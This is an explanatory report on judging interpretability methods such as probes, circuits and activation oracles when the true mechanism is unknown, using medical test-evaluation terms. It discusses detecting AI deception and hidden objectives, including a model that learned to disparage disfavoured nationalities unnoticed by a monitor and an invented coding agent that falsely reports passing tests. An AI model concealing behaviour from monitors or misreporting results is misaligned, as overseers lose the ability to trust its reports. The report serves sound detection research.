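# Evaluating interpretability methods when the true model mechanism is unknown

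## The problem and the terms borrowed from medical testing

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. An interpretability method is a procedure that reads or alters a network's internals to arrive at a claim about a mechanism, which is the internal computation behind a particular behaviour. These claims range from the modest, such as that two parts of a language model together let it continue a repeated sequence, to the alarming, such as that the model conceals an objective from its users.

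Developers design the training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms that a network learns from it, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Claims that a trained model contains a particular circuit or hidden objective are therefore hard to check, because researchers have no known mechanism to compare them with. The paper adds that people in the field have often treated their hypotheses as conclusions.

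Work on networks trained to carry out group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic) shows that an explanation can seem complete when it isn't. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues used representation theory to explain the algorithm these networks learned. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a framework that incorporated them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts this episode and warns that several competing explanations can fit all the available observations.

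Medicine has a similar problem. Many diseases have no error-free test, so epidemiologists must evaluate a new test against a fallible standard or without any comparison. They have developed terms and many statistical methods for this, and much of this work applies to interpretability methods that take the form of a test.

### What the methods do

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. The parts that compute them, here called components, are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each token.

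A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may never use it.

Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it. The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million entries inserted, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

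Activation patching is an experiment on the running model. Researchers save activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and substitute some of them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, those activations contribute to the difference between the model's answers to the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts have in common, such as the answer being a city.

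Researchers can repeat this across the network to assemble a circuit, a set of components and connections that together contribute to a behaviour. In one small two-layer model, an early attention head passes information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses it to find what followed the current token earlier, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. Larger models are seldom this neat, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance.

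Steering means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts that it answers. If adding the vector changes the behaviour, the vector has causal influence, but it may act through several routes at once, so the change does not by itself explain the behaviour.

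The newest of these methods use one language model to describe another's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations given as input. They tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracles named the word with 21 per cent accuracy, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The secret word is an example of a planted mechanism or behaviour, which researchers deliberately put into a model and therefore know is there. A natural mechanism arises in ordinary training without anyone specifying it.

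An oracle's fluent answers can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe explainers that reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then guess an explanation from it, which anyone who read the prompt could have done. Oracles can also fail in the opposite way, by not reporting a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present from whether the oracle can put it into words, and reports fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

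### From a method to a test

A circuit is a diagram, a probe gives a score and an oracle gives a passage of text. To get an error rate from any of them, researchers need a unit to count and a rule for calling each unit positive or negative. In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) likewise treat a diagnostic test in medicine as a decision rule, so that changing the rule changes the test.

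A case can be a component or a connection between components. ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically, patches a network's connections one at a time and removes each one if patching it changes the output by less than a set threshold. Here each connection is a case, and a connection that stays in the circuit is a positive result.

For a deception probe, the natural unit is usually a transcript. The probe may give a score at every token, so the rule needs a way to combine the scores (such as their average or maximum) and a threshold at which the transcript counts as deceptive.

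For a claim about a hidden objective, the unit is a whole model. A hypothetical rule could be to question an oracle about activations from fifty prompts and call the model positive if at least ten answers name the same concealed goal. The choice of unit also determines the sample size. Ten thousand transcripts from three models provide only three cases for a claim about models, although they provide ten thousand for a claim about transcripts.

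The threshold matters as much as the unit. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard for studies of medical test accuracy, asks researchers to define and justify the threshold for a positive result and to say whether they set it in advance or by exploration. Tuning the threshold on the same cases used to calculate the error rates will make the test look more accurate than it is. Choosing the wording of a question to an oracle on those cases can have the same effect, since the wording is part of the rule. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and chose between them using a separate set of validation prompts.

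Some results will be neither positive nor negative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation on safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. Fierenz and colleagues warn that excluding such results in medicine tends to remove the hard cases, such as patients who are mildly ill or whose other complaints resemble the disease, and so inflates both of the usual measures of accuracy. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand how the rule treats vague answers.

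### The two-by-two table

A test's target condition is the property it is supposed to detect, and the index test is the test under evaluation. Suppose researchers apply an index test to 200 models, of which 20 have a hidden objective. The numbers are invented.

| | Hidden objective present | Hidden objective absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Test positive** | 16 | 18 |
| **Test negative** | 4 | 162 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target condition that test positive, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that test negative, here 162 of 180, or 90 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 20 of 200, or 10 per cent.

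Someone holding a single test result wants to know something else: the probability that this result is correct. That is its predictive value. Of the 34 positive results 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 47 per cent, while 162 of the 166 negative results are correct, which gives a negative predictive value of 98 per cent. Predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the test:

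positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If only 1 model in 100 had a hidden objective, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 7 per cent, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity also vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had.

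In their evaluation framework, Barez and colleagues use "specificity" to mean the degree to which intervening on a component affects the target behaviour and leaves other behaviours alone. Their term describes a component, whereas specificity in medical testing is a rate of correct negative results over many cases. The rest of this report uses the medical sense.

Filling in the columns of the table requires knowing which models really have a hidden objective. The reference standard is the source of that judgement, and a gold standard is a reference standard that makes no errors. When the reference is wrong, cases are put in the wrong column. If an index test correctly flags a model that the reference missed, the result is counted as a false positive, so a new test that is better than the reference can appear worse.

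Circuit research often uses intervention as its reference. Researchers keep a candidate circuit intact, replace the signals everywhere else with activations from other inputs, and score the circuit's faithfulness by how much of the model's original output is preserved. Barez and colleagues call measured intervention effects the ground truth in their protocol, but these effects establish only what a given intervention does, which is narrower than establishing the mechanism. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. Among candidate circuits from four discovery methods, a standard faithfulness score ranked the behaviourally worse candidate higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. A reference standard that errs this often can still be useful, but researchers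 should not treat it as a gold standard.

### Four ways to proceed without a gold standard

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on judging a medical test when the gold standard is missing or does not exist. It sorts the methods into four groups by what researchers can compare the test with, and each group has a counterpart in interpretability.

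The largest group, with 51 statistical methods, is for studies in which a gold standard exists but only some patients receive it, perhaps because it is expensive or invasive. Analysing only those patients can produce verification bias, the error that arises when researchers use the test's own result to choose which cases to check further. An AI developer would have this problem if they ran a probe over a million transcripts and had people investigate only the ones it flagged. They would never find the deceptive transcripts that the probe missed, so its sensitivity would look close to perfect. The methods in this group still require a way to establish the correct answer for the cases that are checked. This is conceivable for some questions about transcripts, such as whether a statement in one is false, but much less so for questions about mechanisms.

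The next group contains seven correction methods for cases where the reference is imperfect but its sensitivity and specificity are known. They use algebra to calculate the index test's real accuracy from its apparent accuracy. In interpretability, the reference might be a behavioural audit, in which investigators question a model and observe its behaviour, with error rates measured on models that have planted objectives. The correction is only as accurate as those rates, and an audit that catches planted objectives may do worse on natural ones. One of the seven methods gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single corrected figure, which seems to better reflect the uncertainty of using error rates measured on other models.

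Often there are several imperfect references and no trustworthy error rates for any of them. An interpretability team is in this position when it has run a probe, an oracle and a behavioural audit on the same models and has no reason to believe one over the others. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found four approaches:

- Discrepancy analysis sends the cases on which two tests disagree to a further test. The reviewers note that it gives biased estimates and that statisticians generally advise against it. Interpretability researchers do something close to it when they look again only at findings that a second method contradicts, since mistakes on which both methods agree go unexamined.
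- A composite reference combines several tests by a rule fixed in advance. The index test has to stay out of the combination, or it will help to mark its own work. A circuit that researchers find by patching and then confirm by patching runs this risk.
- A panel of experts can decide each case, as when several researchers read all the evidence about a model and vote.
- Latent class models, the subject of a later section, treat the true status as unobserved and infer error rates from how the tests agree.

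Some designs in the remaining group measure only how far two tests agree, or how often a test comes out positive. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so these designs cannot establish accuracy, and the reviewers accept them as exploratory tools alongside other methods. The group also includes laboratory validation and case-control studies, in which researchers know from the start who has the condition and who does not. Experiments with planted mechanisms belong in this group. Their answers are known, but the cases are ones that researchers made or selected for the purpose.

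Few of the methods in the review appear in published clinical work. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suspect this is because the methods are too complicated, or because the statisticians who devise them and the clinicians who might use them read different journals.

### Three kinds of validity

A good score on planted cases is easy to overinterpret, and medicine has a distinction that guards against this. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues ask whether a new test works in the laboratory (analytical validity), whether it works in the patients for whom it is meant (clinical validity), and whether using it leads to better health (clinical utility). Evaluators of genetic tests use the same division. *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, 2005) describes a review process named after these three criteria and a fourth, which covers ethical, legal and social implications.

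Genetic testing shows why the answers can differ. *A proposal of a new evaluation framework towards implementation of genetic tests* defines analytical validity as accuracy in identifying a genetic characteristic, such as a variant in a DNA sequence. Clinical validity covers both the evidence that the gene is associated with the disease and the test's performance in detecting or predicting the disease. A laboratory can identify a variant without error even if the variant has little to do with the disease. Similarly, a probe could pick out a direction in a model's activations every time, even if that direction has little to do with whether the model deceives anyone.

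Researchers test a method's analytical validity by planting a mechanism in a network and checking whether the method detects it under controlled conditions. Such a test yields a sensitivity and a specificity, but only for the planted cases.

To establish clinical validity, researchers must test whether the method's results separate natural models that have the target condition from those that lack it. Natural models are those trained and deployed in the ordinary way. Because the ground truth for these models is unknown, researchers need methods designed for imperfect reference standards.

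Clinical utility concerns decisions, and *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* defines it as an improvement in outcomes or patient management over current practice. For an interpretability method, current practice usually means talking to the model. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) tests when tools that use a model's internals do better than questioning alone. Its models follow a known decision tree, and it limits the number of questions an investigator may ask them. Because the decision trees are planted, *Pando* measures usefulness under laboratory conditions, and the result could differ for a natural model.

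Activation oracles have had mixed results on these questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on three kinds of secret-keeping model, and it beat every earlier method that used the model's internals on all three, which is good evidence of analytical validity. But on one of the three, it did worse than the best method that used no internals, which was having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is". Barez and colleagues report later work in which automated auditing agents gained no clear benefit from having an oracle among their tools. None of these results gives an oracle's sensitivity or specificity for hidden objectives that arose in ordinary training.

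## Stating what the method is supposed to detect

An error rate measures how often a test's results disagree with the true status of the cases, so it has no meaning until that status is defined. "This probe detects deception with 90 per cent sensitivity" could refer to single statements, whole conversations or whole models. It could cover every false statement or only calculated lies. A reader who guesses wrong may use the probe for a task it hasn't been tested on.

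### The unit of the claim

The choice of unit can greatly change a method's specificity. GPT-2 small, an old language model that circuit researchers still use often, has 156 components and, by the count in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), 32,491 connections between them. If the true circuit for some behaviour has 200 connections and a method selects 200 wrong ones, its sensitivity is zero, but its specificity is 99.4 per cent because it correctly leaves out nearly all of the connections that don't belong. If the unit is components instead, and the true circuit has 20 but the method selects 20 wrong ones, its specificity is 85 per cent.

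The same problem affects published scores. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits from five small language models and used two methods to measure how well each circuit performed its task. The strict method keeps only the connections that the search selected. The looser, more common method keeps all outgoing connections from any component that has at least one selected outgoing connection. The looser method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

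The error rates change again when researchers classify models instead of transcripts. Suppose a hypothetical probe has 80 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity on transcripts, and its errors on different transcripts are independent. Researchers run it on 100 transcripts from each model to find out which models deceive people.

| Unit and rule for a positive result | Specificity | Sensitivity if a model deceives in 10 of 100 transcripts | Sensitivity if a model deceives in 1 of 100 transcripts |
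|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: the probe flags it | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| Model: the probe flags at least 1 transcript | 5% | over 99% | 99% |
| Model: the probe flags at least 6 transcripts | 92% | over 99% | 16% |

An honest model passes the one-flag rule only if none of its 100 transcripts triggers a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. The six-flag rule allows for a few false alarms, but it misses most models that deceive rarely. We can't tell from the transcript figures alone how well the probe sorts models. The real figures would also differ from these, since transcripts from the same model probably share features that cause the probe to make errors.

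### Deception as a hard case

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they must say which units have the condition. This is very difficult for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector, because they can't confidently label existing ones as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To apply that label, researchers must know what the system believes and wants.

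A lot of deceptive behaviour doesn't depend on what the deceiver thinks others will believe. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues call this conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. One way to investigate whether the dog is also doing this is to see whether it gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical.

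The same ambiguity arises with models. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned this concealment, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say further investigation is needed to tell.

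Roleplay causes a separate problem, because researchers often get models to lie by placing them in a story. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, has the model play a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the President that every document was safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher. It seldom guessed this for prompts from real users. They caution that asking about a prompt's realism may itself make a model notice that the prompt is artificial.

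A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, so they think the prompt had changed its belief about its own identity. If so, its answers were honest. By contrast, models playing a part in MASK almost always went back to their real identity when told to stop roleplaying.

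These distinctions change the error rates even if the probe's output stays the same. Suppose a probe flags 36 of 40 transcripts that contain a false statement and 6 of 60 that don't. As a detector of false statements, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. Suppose also that the false statements in 30 of those 40 transcripts were roleplay, and that the probe flagged 29 of the 30. As a detector of strategic deception, the probe caught 7 of 10 cases and raised 35 false alarms among the other 90 transcripts, so its sensitivity is 70 per cent and its specificity 61 per cent.

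Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that each helps without solving them:

- Researchers can look for known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model itself believes to be untrue. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a lie told to deceive is always one of them. But this still requires knowing what the model believes, and it's unclear whether a line spoken in a roleplay counts as false.
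- They can take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. A written plan to deceive usually settles the matter. The absence of one doesn't, and a detector tested only on written plans may have learned to recognise talk about deception.
- They can fine-tune a model to hold a false belief, or to lie more. Training changes what a model does, however, and someone must still check what it believes. Attempts to implant a belief by training on documents from a fictional world work for some beliefs and fail for others, especially implausible ones.
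- They can study agents at work, whose actions may contradict what they say. Natural settings also offer more innocent explanations for suspicious behaviour.
- They can train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises. It might, but finding out would take the confirmed examples of strategic deception that they lack.

Smith and colleagues suggest in passing that researchers specify an observable behaviour that the detector should catch. This is probably the most useful suggestion for someone who has to evaluate a probe now. Such a target is much harder to fake, although it is no longer strategic deception.

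### Whether one true mechanism exists

Saying that a component does or doesn't belong to the circuit for a behaviour assumes that the behaviour has exactly one circuit. The target condition for claims about circuits may therefore be less simple than it looks, even though these claims don't mention beliefs or intentions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a candidate circuit, researchers fix every node outside it at 0 and compare its output with the full network's.

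| Nodes in the circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all match the network perfectly, but they route the signal differently. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between "A only" and "B only". Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and the circuit here is not identifiable from ordinary inputs. Forcing each node to 1 in turn makes it identifiable, because only "A and B" then gives the right output every time.

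A method's error rates depend on the reference standard. A method that reports only B has a sensitivity of 100 per cent if the reference standard is "B only", 50 per cent if it is "A and B", and zero if it is "A only".

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations could fit a network trained to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for the logic gates its units could be implementing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations.

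They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for places where it could be running. They counted a match as perfect if swapping internal values between inputs always had the effect on the network's output that the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, but found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are underestimates because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but it did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. In a bigger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

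The implications for language models are less clear. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. This suggests that the search returns one of many interchangeable versions of a single computation, which would make the differences between circuits fairly harmless.

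Mahale got a more worrying result on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. He ran a circuit search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. He then converted each circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour arises and how widely it is distributed. Two circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

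Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the figure dropped to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. So the circuits carry information, but an auditor could still easily reach a different conclusion by choosing different settings. Mahale also found almost no correlation in how the circuits functioned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are interchangeable. He studied one model and one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues used other models, another task and another search method, so each result may hold for its own case. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

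### What causal abstraction can settle

Causal abstraction is the theory behind matching algorithms to networks. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if a map connects the algorithm's variables to the network's activations such that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding activations. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after researchers set a variable and its corresponding activations to the values they take on another input.

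Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that the network solves the task. It guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and such a map could be extremely overfitted. But in experiments the team also learned non-linear maps that scored 100 per cent for language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

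With linear maps, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This result therefore depends largely on the restriction to linear maps, which is an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the assumption some support, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that the more flexible linear maps can connect causally unrelated features, making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

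### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Non-identifiability is one of four failures that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes. They are worth keeping apart because they need different remedies.

Estimation error comes from limited data, chance differences between runs and missing statistical corrections, and standard statistics can deal with it. For example, if a researcher tests 200 directions in a network's activations for a correlation with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten will pass even if none is related to sentiment.

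Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences store them in layered, non-linear "onion" representations. A researcher who allows only linear explanations will get a poor fit to these networks no matter how much data they collect.

Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, as "A only" and "B only" do on ordinary inputs. More data of the same kind won't distinguish them, but a new intervention might.

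The last failure is a mismatch between the measure and the claim. Researchers can train a probe to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations for its name. The probe measures whether the information is available in those activations. It does not show which part of the network computed the information, so it cannot establish that the model's layers worked out a map of the world. In a test on one small model, the vectors entering the first layer already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location.

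Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that mismatches of this kind are common in published work, and they sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification." For instance, researchers who conclude from a patching experiment that the output changed through the proposed mechanism must assume that the patch did not activate another, normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing, and none had a section stating such assumptions. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part.

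These papers were chosen deliberately and coded by one person, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and found the same substitution in 19 or 26 of them, depending on how disagreements were resolved. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

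Lin and Liu put most weight on the finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders had only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and abstracts seldom show what sections a paper contains. The audit of ten papers is small, but it is better evidence because it included a search of the main text.

### Defining truth as correct prediction

If several explanations fit, researchers can stop asking which one is the true mechanism and ask which predicts the network's behaviour. This is the pragmatist position, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives it a precise form. Researchers state three things in advance: a set of queries, meaning inputs and interventions, with a weight for each; the kinds of explanation they will consider; and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is then

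L(e) = the weighted average, over all queries q, of the error between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q.

In the network with nodes A and B, with the four queries in the table weighted equally, "A only" and "B only" each get one query wrong and score 0.25. "Neither" gets three wrong and scores 0.75. "A and B" scores 0, so it is the correct explanation for this set of queries. If the set had contained only the two ordinary inputs, three circuits would have tied at 0. When at least one permitted explanation gets every query right, adding queries can rule out others that scored 0 on the smaller set, but it can't make any new explanation correct.

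The main advantage is that researchers can now establish the correct answers by running the network, carrying out each intervention and recording the result. For example, they could count a component as part of the circuit if replacing its activation with its value from another prompt changes the answer on at least 10 per cent of these prompts. They could then calculate a method's sensitivity and specificity. Smith and colleagues treat beliefs similarly, holding that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the model does.

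Researchers give up any claim about queries outside the set. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men in other professions. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it could be detecting men, which would not. Both explanations predict every case in the training data. A sentence about a male nurse could distinguish them, but only if researchers think to include one in the set of queries.

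Researchers can also choose queries that favour the explanation they already prefer. The pragmatist framework doesn't prevent this. It only requires them to report the choice. And in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

A realist, who holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, will object that good prediction is evidence of truth, not the definition of truth. The pragmatist can answer that realists face the same problem, because they also need evidence that singles out their algorithm. This answer seems right for circuits but is less satisfying for hidden objectives. People worry about hidden objectives mainly in situations that evaluators can't stage, such as a model having a real opportunity to escape oversight, so correct predictions on staged queries do little to reduce that worry.

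### A template for a testable claim

Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting which alternatives remain open. Together with a unit, a threshold and a reference standard, these requirements make a usable template. The invented example below concerns a coding agent that sometimes reports success after its tests have failed.

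| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A probe detects one coding agent's knowingly false reports of test results. |
| Type of claim | Association. The claim does not say that the probed activations cause the false reports. |
| Target condition | The agent reports that all tests passed, the log shows that the last run failed, and the agent says so when asked separately about the same log. |
| Unit and population | One transcript, from 1,000 consecutive transcripts of ordinary coding work. |
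| Index test | The average probe score over the report, positive above a threshold chosen on other transcripts. |
| Reference standard | A comparison of the report with the log, plus the separate question, for every transcript. |
| Main assumption | The answer to the separate question reflects what the agent believed when it wrote the report. |
| Test of the assumption | Ask the question in three wordings and count how often the answers conflict. If they often do, claim only that the probe detects false reports. |
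| Rival explanation | The probe responds to failed tests, whether or not the agent reports them honestly. |
| Negative controls | Transcripts in which tests failed and the agent said so. |
| Results that would refute the claim | Sensitivity below 80 per cent, specificity below 95 per cent, or alarms on more than 10 per cent of the negative controls. |
| Outside the claim | Strategic deception, other agents, and false statements about anything else. |

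The separate question is meant to exclude transcripts in which the agent misread the log, and the definition avoids judging what the agent wanted. The negative controls need their own limit because a useless probe could still have high overall specificity. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 transcripts contain a knowingly false report and 40 contain an honest report of failed tests. A probe that detected only test failures would flag all 60. It would have 100 per cent sensitivity and 96 per cent specificity, and so pass both requirements without detecting dishonesty.

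## Testing on networks that contain no mechanism

The honest reports of failed tests in the coding example are negative controls, meaning cases known to lack the target condition. A whole network can also be a negative control. Researchers take a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for, such as one with random weights, run their complete analysis on it and count the findings. Every finding is a false positive, so the count is direct evidence about the method's specificity. This is also the easiest check available, because it doesn't require knowing how any trained model works, and most versions require no training.

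The best-known precedent is a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and collects similar results for neural networks. An early one concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights.

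Using more control networks allows a tighter upper limit on a method's false positive rate. If that rate is f, the chance that the method finds nothing in n independent controls is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on f with 95 per cent confidence. If the method finds nothing in 100 control networks, the limit is about 3 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for 20 networks and 95 per cent for a single network.

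### What each control can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to random weights, which suit different claims. In the table below, embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

| Control | What researchers change | False explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Every weight, including the embeddings | The model learned this, when it really comes from the architecture, the input text or the analysis |
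| Reinitialised blocks | The weights of some or all layers, but not the embeddings | These layers compute this, when it was already in the embeddings or comes from other layers |
| Rotated representations | The axes of the activation space, by applying a random rotation to saved activations | These particular neurons are meaningful, when arbitrary directions would look just as good |
| Shuffled labels | Which label goes with which input | The activations predict the label, when the probe is only fitting noise |
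| Early checkpoints | The network, by using a copy saved before the behaviour appeared | This produces the behaviour, when the model had it long before it could do the task |

An unsuitable control gives false reassurance or no information. Rotating the activations preserves all distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe scores the same before and after. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe can fit noise, but not whether the network learned anything. An early checkpoint is a negative control only if researchers have confirmed that it lacks the behaviour.

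### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The team ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and a simple probe predicted the opinion better than chance.

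The correlations are false positives like those in the dead salmon study, and correcting for the number of tests removes them. The probe's success is probably genuine. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can use the activations from a word like "awful" to predict sentiment. The result is a false positive only if it is taken as evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment.

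For claims about learning, the paper proposes a formal test. Researchers compute a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks. Then

p = (1 + the number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the 5 per cent threshold.

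The team ran this test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised networks. On identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks.

The third task was the location probe from the previous section, where the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. The team kept the trained embeddings and randomised the later layers, and the figure fell to about 38 per cent after the last random layer. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the trained layers added something to what the embeddings contained.

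The film review test measures only whether training improved this probe's score on these data, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Averaging the activations over a review lets a probe work much like a word counter, which may leave a trained network little room to do better. The team suggests that a task whose answer can't be read directly from the tokens would make a useful contrast.

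### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

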